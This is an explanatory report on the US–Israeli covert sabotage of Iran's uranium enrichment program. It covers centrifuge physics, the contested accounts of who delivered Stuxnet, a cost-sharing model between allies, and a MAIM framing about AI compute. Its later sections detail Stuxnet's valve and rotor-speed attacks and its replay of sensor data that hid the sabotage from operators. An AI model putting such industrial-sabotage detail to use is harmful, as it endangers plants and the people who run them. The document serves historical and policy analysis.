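# US–Israeli covert sabotage of Iran's enrichment program, and whether covert action could cheaply restrain AI compute projects

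## Iran's enrichment program and the states that wanted it slowed

From the mid-2000s, the United States and Israel secretly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. Enriched uranium can fuel power reactors or bombs, and the two governments wanted to delay Iran's ability to make bombs. Their most famous tool was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, by tampering with the industrial controllers that ran them. Neither government has formally admitted its part. The episode has drawn new attention since 2025, when a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suggested that states could deter one another's bids for dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage them. How far the lessons from Iran apply to AI depends a good deal on what enrichment involves and on how badly Iran's centrifuges worked even without interference.

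### How a centrifuge plant enriches uranium

Natural uranium is almost all U-238. Only about 0.7% of it is U-235, the lighter isotope, whose atoms split easily enough to drive a reactor or a bomb. A typical power reactor needs fuel with 3–5% U-235, while Oelrich and Barzashka's *How a Centrifuge Works* puts the figure for a weapon at 80–95%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by weight.

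They first combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at moderate temperatures. They feed the gas into a rotor, a tube that spins about its long axis at very high speed. The spinning pushes the heavier molecules slightly closer to the wall than the lighter ones. A slow circulation of gas along the tube then carries the lighter molecules toward one end and the heavier ones toward the other, so the gas leaves one end slightly richer in U-235 and the other end slightly poorer.

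A single centrifuge handles little gas and enriches it only slightly. Operators therefore run many side by side as a stage to handle more gas, and pass each stage's output to the next to raise the enrichment. The linked stages form a cascade. Until 2012 Iran's standard cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner 2013), a study of Stuxnet and the plant it attacked. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp 2008) estimates that reaching weapons grade with an early centrifuge takes 30 to 40 stages. But a shorter cascade is only a limited safeguard, because operators can feed reactor-grade product back into it and begin turning that product into bomb material within days.

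Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

where each x is the fraction of U-235 in that stream. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material gets purer in either direction, so the total measures how far the plant has pulled them apart.

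If the plant leaves 0.4% U-235 in its waste, a kilogram of 3.5% uranium takes about 10 kg of natural uranium and 3.6 SWU, and a kilogram of 90% uranium, the usual weapons grade, takes about 170 SWU. Roughly 105 of those 170 SWU go into reaching 3.5%, because most of the unwanted U-238 has been removed by then. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, while 3.5% uranium has about 28. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* similarly puts reactor-grade uranium about two-thirds of the way to a bomb.

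This is why analysts watch the stockpile of enriched uranium more closely than the number of machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235 as enough that nobody can rule out a bomb. At 90% enrichment that much takes about 4,700 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium, and about 1,800 if it starts from some 800 kg of 3.5% material. Take a plant with 6,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, each doing about 0.8 SWU a year, the estimate in Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. It would need about a year in the first case and four and a half months in the second. (Wood and colleagues put the gain from pre-enriched feed a little higher, at about a factor of three.)

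The more highly enriched uranium already is, the less work it takes to bring it to weapons grade. By June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates that producing it had taken about 55,330 separative work units (SWU) and that enriching all of it to 90% would take only 564 more. American and Israeli bombing that month destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still could not account for the highly enriched uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Destroying centrifuges slows the growth of a stockpile but does not remove the uranium they have already enriched.

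A count of installed centrifuges can also mislead because not all of them are working. In October 2011 Iran had installed around 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz but was feeding gas to only about 6,000, and the IAEA cautioned that some of those might not be enriching either.

### A bad centrifuge in large numbers

The centrifuge was the IR-1, which derived from a Dutch design that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied while working for the European enrichment consortium Urenco. Khan took the drawings home, used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later sold parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran got its first set in 1987.

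The IR-1 was a poor machine even by the standards of its time. A table by Marvin Miller of MIT, reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006), lists the Pakistani original at 1–3 SWU a year, against 40 for a modern Urenco centrifuge and 300 for the large American one. Much of the gap comes from speed. A centrifuge's output rises at least with the square of its rotor's wall speed, which depends on how strong the rotor is for its weight. The IR-1's aluminum rotor reached about 350 meters a second, while carbon fiber rotors reach 700. Iran's machines fell short of even the low end of the rated output. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculated from IAEA data that the average machine peaked at about 0.92 SWU a year in early 2010 and had fallen to 0.74 by August 2011.

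The IR-1 also broke often. Its long rotor, made of short aluminum tubes joined by flexible steel bellows, bends at certain natural frequencies. The rotor must pass through those frequencies without breaking each time the machine speeds up or slows down, so it has to be machined and balanced very precisely. The gas inside must also stay close to a vacuum. If the pressure rises, more gas presses on the rotor wall, and if it rises far enough, the gas turns solid, the rotor loses its balance and the machine crashes. Langner thinks Iran probably ran its centrifuges at reduced pressure to spare the rotors, which would help explain why the machines achieved at best half their theoretical output.

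Iran made up for the poor quality of its IR-1 centrifuges by building many of them. Langner argues that it could manufacture them faster than they failed, and it fitted each one with valves that isolated it when it broke down, so the rest of the cascade could keep running. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described plans for a pilot plant with 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz and a commercial plant with 50,000. At 0.8 SWU apiece, those 50,000 would have done the work of about 1,000 Urenco machines. But by 2011 sanctions had left Iran short of the special steel for the bellows, according to experts close to the IAEA who spoke to Albright and Walrond.

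Because the plant's centrifuges often broke on their own, a saboteur could break a few more and might not raise suspicion. But the plant's designers had expected constant breakage and kept replacements coming, so the plant could also absorb a good deal of damage.

### From the exposure of Natanz to the restart

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site at Natanz at a press conference. Iran had by then been working on centrifuges in secret for more than fifteen years. President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the site, according to USIP's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, and in February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. IAEA inspectors then discovered enrichment experiments that Iran had failed to report, and traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come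 from abroad.

Britain, France and Germany asked Iran to stop enriching while they negotiated, and in November 2003 it did, though it is unclear how much this slowed the program. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, said two years later that Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. Langner suspects that Iranian engineers used the pause to design the pressure controls that later let their unreliable cascades run.

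Iran resumed making centrifuges in June 2004. The talks broke down in August 2005, just as a new and more combative president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, took office, and in September the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. In January 2006 Iran told the agency that it would start enriching again. The board voted on February 4 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. A week later Iran was testing a single centrifuge, according to ISIS (2007), an American research institute. By April it had a full cascade of 164 centrifuges running and announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5%. The Security Council demanded a halt in July, but Iran refused.

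### The peaceful purpose and the Amad Project

Iran has consistently said that it enriches uranium to fuel civilian reactors. A country can reasonably argue for doing this at home even when foreign fuel is cheaper, because it avoids depending on suppliers who may be hostile. Wood and colleagues point out that if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price, it would add less than 10% to the cost of nuclear power. But Natanz was badly suited to supplying reactors. Albright and Walrond thought it unlikely ever to fuel even one the size of Iran's power station at Bushehr. A bomb needs far less separative work than a big reactor does, and by the figures above, even the 6,000 machines enriching in 2011 could in principle have supplied about one bomb a year.

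There is also evidence that Iran once worked on the bomb itself. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. According to information the agency received, the later part of this work took place under the AMAD Plan, usually called the Amad Project, which was led by the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), was a warhead for the Shahab-3 ballistic missile.

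Iran denied that the project had ever existed. Much of the evidence for the project came from other governments' intelligence, which calls for some caution, but the IAEA judged the material credible overall, and Iran confirmed a good part of what the agency had learned about the organizations involved. Some of Iran's explanations also failed when inspectors could check them. Satellite images supported reports that in 2000 the Parchin military complex held a large cylinder, reportedly a chamber for contained explosive tests. Iran said the building there had always stored chemicals for explosives. Samples that the IAEA obtained in 2015, after Iran had refurbished the building and scraped the ground around it, did not support this.

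According to the same assessment, the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it stopped as an organized effort in late 2003. Some of it continued afterward, including computer modeling of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009 that the agency called incomplete and fragmented. So when Iran began enriching again in 2006, it probably had no organized weapons project. But it had a growing plant for producing fissile material, the hardest step in making a weapon, and had already done some research on the other steps.

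### Who wanted it slowed, and who would pay

Israel felt most exposed because Iran's Shahab-3 missile could reach it, most of its population lives on a narrow strip of coast, and President Ahmadinejad had publicly looked forward to its disappearance in October 2005. Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons and might have relied on deterrence, but its leaders thought even a handful of Iranian bombs would be too dangerous to live with. Israel had already bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep a hostile state from getting nuclear weapons, and it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 for the same reason. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was a harder target because its main halls were underground.

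An Iranian bomb would have posed a different threat to the United States, which worried about its troops and allies in the region and about how other countries would respond. Wood and colleagues noted that many Persian Gulf states announced an interest in nuclear power soon after Iran's centrifuges became popular at home, and suggested that this might not be a coincidence. An Israeli air strike could also have pulled the United States into another war while it was still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges* states that President George W. Bush turned down a secret Israeli request for bunker-busting bombs and in 2008 reportedly authorized covert sabotage. The work must have started before 2008, since according to Langner someone uploaded an early version of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning site in 2007.

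"Covert" has a narrower meaning here than "secret". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) explains that, under US law, a covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends its own role to stay hidden and unacknowledged. People may see the effects, but they are not supposed to be able to trace them to the sponsor. A clandestine operation conceals the activity itself. A bombing in a centrifuge hall can be covert but hardly clandestine, whereas tampering that wrecks a centrifuge can be both for as long as the engineers think the machine failed on its own. The president has to approve a covert action in a written finding and generally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees beforehand. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, thought it safest to assume that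 the American role would become public at some point. After that, a sponsor can still hope to keep deniability, the ability to avoid admitting an operation that many people already suspect.

A year's delay in Iran's program would also benefit Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Europe, and nobody could have excluded them for not contributing. Suppose ten states each value such a delay at 1 and the sabotage costs 3. Together they would gain 10, but no single state would gain enough to justify the cost, and each would do best if another state acted. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It eases when one state cares much more than the rest. A state that values the delay at 4 will carry out the sabotage alone, and the other nine will benefit without contributing. Two states could have played that role in Iran's case. Israel was the exposed state, which would suffer most if the program succeeded.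 The United States was the dominant state, powerful enough to provide security that others also enjoy and with its own reasons to want it.

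## What the United States and Israel each contributed and gained

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet together, in a cyber campaign reportedly code-named Olympic Games. The fullest account is *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article adapted from Sanger's book. He spent 18 months interviewing current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom agreed to be named. An earlier *Times* article, *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), also relies largely on unnamed experts and officials, and the two articles are not independent because Sanger worked on both. But *The Washington Post* separately reported in June 2012 that American and Israeli experts had made the worm, in a story partly reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli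 Experts* (2012). It is therefore fairly well established that the two countries made Stuxnet together, but much less certain which of them did which part.

### Two presidents' decisions

According to Sanger, the idea reached President Bush in 2006, when he had few good options. European governments disagreed about what sanctions would cost their own economies, and Bush had little credibility in accusing another country after his false claims about Iraq's weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged him to consider a military strike. The administration reviewed a strike several times and concluded that it would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supply chain for years, including power supplies altered to blow up, but this had little effect.

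General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit at US Strategic Command, then joined intelligence officials in a new proposal to get code into the computers controlling the centrifuges. One participant recalled that the planners hoped only to "throw a little sand in the gears" and slow Iran down for a while. Bush was skeptical but approved the plan.

Broad and colleagues trace the program's political origins to the last months of Bush's presidency, which ended in January 2009. Sanger's date fits better with the early version of Stuxnet that surfaced in 2007, although the two accounts may refer to different authorizations.

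Days before Barack Obama's inauguration, Bush urged him to preserve two classified programs, Olympic Games and the drone campaign in Pakistan, and Obama did. He received updates every few weeks and authorized each new step. In the summer of 2010, after the worm had spread far beyond Natanz, he asked his advisers whether to shut the program down. They told him that it was unclear how much Iran knew and that the code was still doing damage, so he let the attacks continue. Neither *Times* article names the Israeli leader who approved Israel's part.

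### What each side put in

American planners had to know how the controllers were connected to the centrifuges before anyone could attack the controllers, so they first wrote a "beacon", a small piece of code that would map the plant's computers and send the map back to the National Security Agency (NSA). This took months. The NSA then wrote the worm with Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit. American officials thought the unit's technical skill rivaled the NSA's, and they considered Israel's detailed intelligence about operations inside Natanz vital.

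The partners then needed centrifuges to practice on. Libya had bought P-1s, the Pakistani machines from which Iran's IR-1 derives, and handed them over when it gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The United States kept them at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. According to Sanger, officials borrowed some of them and spread the tests over several national laboratories, so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess the purpose. After several false starts, the worm destroyed the test centrifuges, and toward the end of Bush's term someone laid out the rubble of one on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

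The 2011 article credits Israel with testing the worm. Broad and colleagues reported that Israel had rows of centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's spinning at Dimona, the center of its nuclear weapons program, and one American expert told them that the worm worked because "the Israelis tried it out". The United States had less success with the P-1 centrifuges that the Tennessee laboratory sent to England for tests with the British, which were too crude to spin properly. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli bomb, had heard that Israel mastered the design with great difficulty, though he said he had no specific knowledge about Israel and Stuxnet.

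Both accounts may be right. The American tests ended while Bush was still in office, and the Dimona tests reportedly took place in the two years before January 2011. The Americans may have proved that the idea worked, and the Israelis may have tested later versions of the worm.

Some other reported contributions are harder to establish. In early 2008 the Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, began working with Siemens to study weaknesses in the company's industrial controllers. Both described this as routine security work, and the laboratory would not comment on its classified missions. If Stuxnet was already inside Natanz by 2007, the study could only have helped with later versions. The United States also tried to keep such equipment out of Iran. In April 2009 it pressed for a halt to a shipment of 111 boxes of Siemens controllers in Dubai, and the United Arab Emirates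 blocked it.

An analysis published the day after the 2011 article, RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011), points out how unusual all this was. Allies sometimes develop a weapon together, as the United States and Britain did with nuclear weapons, but they rarely share intelligence collection, weapons development and a covert operation all at once. (How the two governments divided the money is not publicly known.)

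### The Dutch route into Natanz

Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in or infect equipment that was going there. Sanger's sources mentioned only engineers and maintenance workers, some of them spies and others unwitting. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* has since published two accounts that are more specific but conflict with each other.

NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarizes a newspaper investigation into the Dutch role. In 2004 the American and Israeli services asked the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, to find a way into Natanz. The AIVD had watched A. Q. Khan's network for decades, and in 2000 it had broken into Iranian defense email. It set up two front companies with Iranian staff and fake track records. The Iranians distrusted the first company, but the second got an Iranian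 engineer into the plant several times as a technician. He collected details of the control systems, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the Stuxnet worm, and around September 2007 he brought the worm in on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch contribution to the newspaper, which also reported that Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens systems and that Britain and France helped in ways still unknown.

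The newspaper published the second account in January 2024, after two more years of work in which it spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch services. It now identified the infiltrator as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), he was an engineer who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, and the AIVD recruited him in 2005. He died in a motorcycle crash in Dubai two years after the operation. The Dutch trade publication Computable adds that the worm most likely entered in a water pump, not on a USB stick, and that van Sabben probably did not know the details.

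The two versions disagree about the man's nationality, how he delivered the worm, and what the Dutch knew. In the 2019 version, the Americans and Israelis supplied the AIVD with a virus and told it the time had come to infiltrate. In the 2024 version, the AIVD knew it was helping to sabotage Iran's program but not that its agent was carrying a computer worm, and the Dutch cabinet knew nothing about his role.

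The 2024 version has broader sourcing, and the newspaper deserves some credit for correcting its own scoop, but the account lacks official confirmation. The interior minister, Hugo de Jonge, told parliament that secrecy law prevented him from responding to the substance, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), the official record of questions and answers. The parliamentary committee that oversees the services discussed the matter with ministers on January 18, 2024, and then "saw no reason to ask further questions", according to the Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services' *Annual report 2024* (2025). The ministers may have had a good answer, or the committee may simply have chosen not to pursue the matter. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher whom Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* quotes at length, cautions that nobody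 can say for certain that the AIVD actively took part.

An older report gives the story some indirect support. In late August 2008, almost two years before Stuxnet became public, the newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the AIVD had run an infiltration and sabotage operation in Iran, had shared the results with the CIA, and had just recalled an agent for fear of an American air attack. Lewis (2008), in *Sabotage! Dutch-style*, doubted that an attack was imminent but found the rest plausible. The operation involved parts for missiles and launchers, so it does not show that the Dutch delivered Stuxnet, but it does suggest that they had people in Iran who could have. On balance, it seems likely that the Dutch helped in reaching Natanz, though the courier's identity is still uncertain.

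### Keeping Israel from bombing

The Americans' second reason for bringing Israel in was to stop it from bombing Iran. Several officials told Sanger that Israel would hold off only if it believed the sabotage was working, and that the only way to convince it was to involve it deeply in every part of the program. Obama similarly told his aides that if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, because Israel might attack and start a war that could spread across the region.

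Washington probably entered the partnership for practical help and later deepened it partly to restrain Israel from bombing Natanz. Israel contributed programmers and intelligence on Natanz, which the Americans would have wanted even if Israel had never considered an airstrike. If the 2019 Dutch account is right, the two services were already working together in 2004, about four years before Israel asked Bush for bunker-busting bombs. The depth of the cooperation fits restraint better, because Washington would have had little reason to show Israel everything else if it had only wanted help.

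The restraint motive also warrants some caution because it comes from officials who had helped to run the sabotage and had every reason to describe it as a way of preventing a war.

When Israel asked for the bombs, its officials told the White House that an air strike would set Iran back by roughly three years. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015. Broad and colleagues inferred that Israel believed it had gained at least as much time as a strike would have bought. To hold Israel back, the sabotage had to convince Israel that Iran was losing time, which it could have done even if the real delay was short. Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, but the sabotage explains only part of that restraint, because Bush had also refused Israel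 the bombs it thought it needed.

Israel seems to have shared the burden of the sabotage, and its involvement probably gave Washington some influence over what Israel did next.

### How allies split the cost

Economists have a standard account of how allies share burdens, which Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated an alliance's security as a collective good, which invites free-riding just as a delay in Iran's program does. Let B_i(D) be the value that ally i places on a total amount of defense D, and let c be the cost of one more unit. Then

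- an ally that pays for itself stops buying where B_i′(D) = c
- the alliance as a whole does best where B_1′(D) + B_2′(D) + … = c

Each ally ignores what its spending is worth to the others, so the alliance buys too little defense. The ally that values defense most, usually the largest, also pays more than its share of the benefits, because its spending already gives the others most of the defense they want. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defense. As one remedy, they suggested that allies split the cost of each additional unit of defense in proportion to what it is worth to each.

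Sabotaging Natanz differed from NATO spending. Israel was much smaller than the United States but probably cared more about the result, so the theory does not clearly predict that the Americans would pay for nearly everything. The contributions were also not interchangeable, which makes free-riding much harder. A small NATO member can skip a tank purchase and still be protected by American tanks, but if Israel had kept its intelligence on Natanz to itself, there might have been no successful operation for it to benefit from.

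An example with invented numbers shows why the two states would cooperate and why they might argue over how to split the cost. Suppose a year's delay is worth 6 to Israel and 5 to the United States. The sabotage would cost either state 8 alone, but only 7 in total if they worked together, because each has things the other lacks. Neither would act alone, since Israel would lose 2 and the United States would lose 3. Together they would gain 11 at a cost of 7, for a net gain of 4. If Israel paid between 2 and 6 and the United States paid the rest, both would be at least as well off as if they did nothing. To divide the net gain evenly, Israel would pay 4 and the United States would pay 3.

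Now suppose that Israel will bomb Iran unless there is a joint operation, and that a strike would leave the United States 4 worse off overall, after counting any delay it brings. The United States will now pay up to 9 for a joint operation, 5 for the delay and 4 to avoid the strike. Even if it paid the operation's full cost of 7, it would end up at minus 2, which is better than minus 4. The threat of a strike makes Israel's bargaining position much stronger, even though Israel contributes nothing new to the operation.

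| Situation (illustrative) | Most Israel would pay | Most the US would pay | Even split of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike in prospect | 6 | 5 | Israel 4, US 3 |
| Israel would otherwise strike, and would gain 0 by it | 6 | 9 | Israel 2, US 5 |
| Israel would otherwise strike, and would gain 2 by it | 4 | 9 | Israel 1, US 6 |

The United States could try to escape this by putting in 8 and doing the sabotage alone, which would leave it at minus 3. That beats minus 4 only if the sabotage also stops the strike, and the officials Sanger cites thought Israel would not trust an operation it had no part in. If Israel bombed anyway, the United States would end up at minus 7. The United States therefore involved Israel partly for America's own benefit.

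Israel has leverage only if its threat to attack is believable. If a strike would leave Israel worse off than doing nothing, the threat is a bluff, and once the Americans know this, the split goes back to the one in the first row. An exposed state therefore has a reason to seem more willing to attack than it is, and its ally has a reason to make an attack less attractive. Bush's refusal to supply the bombs made an Israeli strike less likely to succeed and, at least in this model, reduced what the United States had to give Israel in return for restraint.

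### Restraint by veto in 2026

A dominant state can also tell its ally not to attack. Reports from 2026, after the United States and Israel had openly gone to war with Iran, suggest that Washington has done this at least sometimes. In June, President Donald Trump sought to protect nuclear talks by pressing Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to abort a large retaliatory strike, according to a Ynet account relayed in Israel National News' *The jets were waiting* (2026). In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Israel had called off a multi-day offensive planned for the weekend of October 10 because Trump opposed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's planned October offensive against Iran* recounts that three people familiar with the matter described the planned targets.

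An episode reported in November would be a closer parallel to Olympic Games, because it may have involved a covert operation. Israel's Channel 12 claimed that Netanyahu and the Mossad chief, Roman Gofman, had planned an unspecified action in Iran just before Israel's election on October 27, and that Washington learned of it by accident and stopped it. But The Times of Israel's *PM, Mossad chief planned Iran op just before Israeli election* calls the report unsourced and unconfirmed, and Netanyahu's office denied it. A later story, The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu asked Gofman about op. against Iran without notifying Eyal Zamir*, supports the claim that Netanyahu had raised a covert operation with Gofman without notifying the military chief, but it does not independently establish that the Americans stopped one. The November report is therefore too weak to count as evidence that Washington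 restrained Israel.

However, The Jerusalem Post's *US pushed for lone Israeli Iran operation as midterm elections loom* relays a *Maariv* report that American officials spent part of the autumn pressing Israel to strike alone, so that Israel, not Trump, would bear the political risk before the US midterm elections. *Maariv*'s sources said the officials later backed down. Sources cited in i24NEWS's *Trump considered Iran strike before election, but Israel’s military chief opposed it* (2026) similarly said that Trump had wanted a strike and that the Israeli military chief, Eyal Zamir, had resisted. These accounts are compatible with the *Financial Times* story if Washington changed its mind in early October, but they make it hard to argue that the United States consistently restrained Israel.

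### Sharing the blame and the risk

The American expert who described the Dimona tests said that Washington was also eager for "plausible deniability" in Olympic Games. Having a partner helps with this because, when both states are suspected, the target cannot easily tell which of them did what, and each can stay silent and let suspicion fall on the other.

The drawback is that each partner now depends on the other's judgment about risk, and the two may want different things. In another invented example, a change to the code would make the sabotage more effective, which is worth 2 to Israel and 1 to the United States, but would raise the chance of exposure by 10 percentage points. The harm from exposure would be 5 for Israel and 30 for the United States, perhaps because so much of American life runs on computers that others could attack in the same way. Israel expects to gain 1.5 from the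 change, and the United States expects to lose 2. Israel would want to make the change even though the partnership would expect to lose 0.5 overall.

After the worm escaped in 2010, a briefer told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and added that "we don't know if we were part of that activity". Vice President Joe Biden was angrier and said that the Israelis "went too far". But Sanger wrote that both countries had been aiming at the same critical part of the plant, and that it was unclear who had introduced the error. The story also comes from people on the American side, who had a reason to blame Israel. The briefer's uncertainty is perhaps the most telling detail, because it shows that the two teams had worked together so closely that American officials could not immediately tell whether their own people had taken part in the change. Joint work can make it hard for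 the partners, as well as Iran, to tell who was responsible.

Smaller partners can share the blame for an operation without having a say in its risks. If the 2024 account is right, the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, put its agent in danger without knowing what he was carrying. "The Americans used us," one intelligence source told *de Volkskrant*. *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet*, published in the Iranian government's newspaper Iran Daily, repeated the remark. Some Dutch members of parliament called for an investigation, more than sixteen years after the worm reportedly entered Natanz.

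## How Stuxnet and Fast16 worked

Once inside Natanz, Stuxnet used changes in software to break centrifuges. Early versions tampered with valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and later versions changed the rotors' speed. At about the time work on Stuxnet began, somebody also wrote Fast16, malware that falsified the results of nuclear explosion simulations, most likely Iran's, without breaking any machines. Nobody explained it publicly until 2026.

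### Computers, controllers and machines

Langner divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers. The malware spreads through ordinary computers. From there it reaches the industrial controllers, small dedicated computers that open valves and set motor speeds, and changes what they do. This damages the machines that the controllers run.

An attacker has to plan in the opposite order, starting with what would break the machine. This was easy at Natanz because the weakness of the IR-1's rotor was well known. Too much gas pressure or too much speed can break it. Separate control systems at the plant managed pressure and speed, and the attackers wrote an attack for each. Langner points out that Stuxnet misused the controllers' normal features, which a manufacturer cannot quickly patch as it would a bug.

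Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of the plant. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the worm on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure and speed affect an empty centrifuge differently from a full one. If he is right, a state without its own centrifuges could hardly have built Stuxnet, however good its programmers were.

### The valve attack

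The valve attack used Iran's own safety equipment to sabotage the centrifuges. Iran isolated broken IR-1s with valves, but if these cut off several centrifuges in the same stage, the gas had fewer places to go and the pressure rose in the rest. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve that released the excess gas into a dump system, which other enrichment plants use only in emergencies. A single controller could manage this protection for six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

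*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructed the attack for the security company Symantec from the earliest known version of the worm. The code first checked that the labels on the valves and sensors followed the naming scheme used at Natanz. It also checked that the number of centrifuges in each of the 15 stages fit the plant. It then waited until the cascades had been running steadily, which typically took about a month.

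When the attack began, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each targeted cascade. These included every centrifuge in the two stages at either end, where enriched and depleted gas leave the cascade, but none in the stage where fresh gas enters. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out. The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure, but they stayed shut, probably because the attackers had altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. The code waited until the pressure near the feed point exceeded five times its expected value, or until about two hours had passed. About ten minutes later, it returned control to the plant.

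McDonald and colleagues thought this much pressure could seriously damage the plant and might even turn the gas solid. Langner doubts the attackers wanted that to happen, because solid uranium hexafluoride would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and Iranian engineers could easily have found the cause. If the attackers had wanted a mass crash, they could have left the valves shut and waited. Instead, the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, which suggests to Langner that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

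Nobody outside Iran and the operation knows whether the valve attack worked. McDonald and colleagues infer from its makers' later change of method that it did not fully satisfy them. The attack was also fitted so closely to the plant that a small change to the plant could disable it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

### The speed attack

The attackers built the earliest known version of the new attack on June 22, 2009, twelve days before the old version was programmed to stop spreading. They had probably planned the handover. The new version still contained disabled parts of the valve attack, but it targeted the power supplies that set the speed of each centrifuge's motor.

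An IR-1 normally runs at 1,064 hertz (Hz), or 1,064 turns a second. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* sets out what the worm did to that speed:

1. For about 13 days it only watched, to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 Hz.
2. It raised the speed setting to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume.
3. About 27 days later it lowered the setting to 2 Hz, almost a standstill, and then raised it to 1,064 Hz. This took 50 minutes.
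4. After another 27 days it went back to the high-speed step, and the cycle repeated.

A cascade that ran continuously for a year would have gone through about 14 of these attacks, which together would have lasted less than eight hours.

The high speed was dangerous because of the stress it puts on the rotor. In a thin spinning tube, the stress from the tube's own motion is

σ = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the metal and v is the speed of the wall. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz makes the wall move a third faster and raises the stress by about 76%. The gas also presses harder on the wall. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, 1,410 Hz means a wall speed of 443 meters a second, which is about as much as the aluminum rotor could stand. The institute expected a rotor that reached this speed to fly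 apart, but noted that 15 minutes might be too short to get there. Langner also doubts that the first burst destroyed many centrifuges, since the worm had another attack scheduled for a month later.

Slowing the rotor down is also risky. A drop to 2 Hz and back takes it twice through each of the natural frequencies below its normal speed, and it can break each time. Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could have been the cause.

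### What the operators saw

During the valve attack, the worm played a 21-second recording of normal sensor readings in a loop, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong and the readings did not trigger the automatic alarms. The plant's own control program kept running, but it used the same false readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

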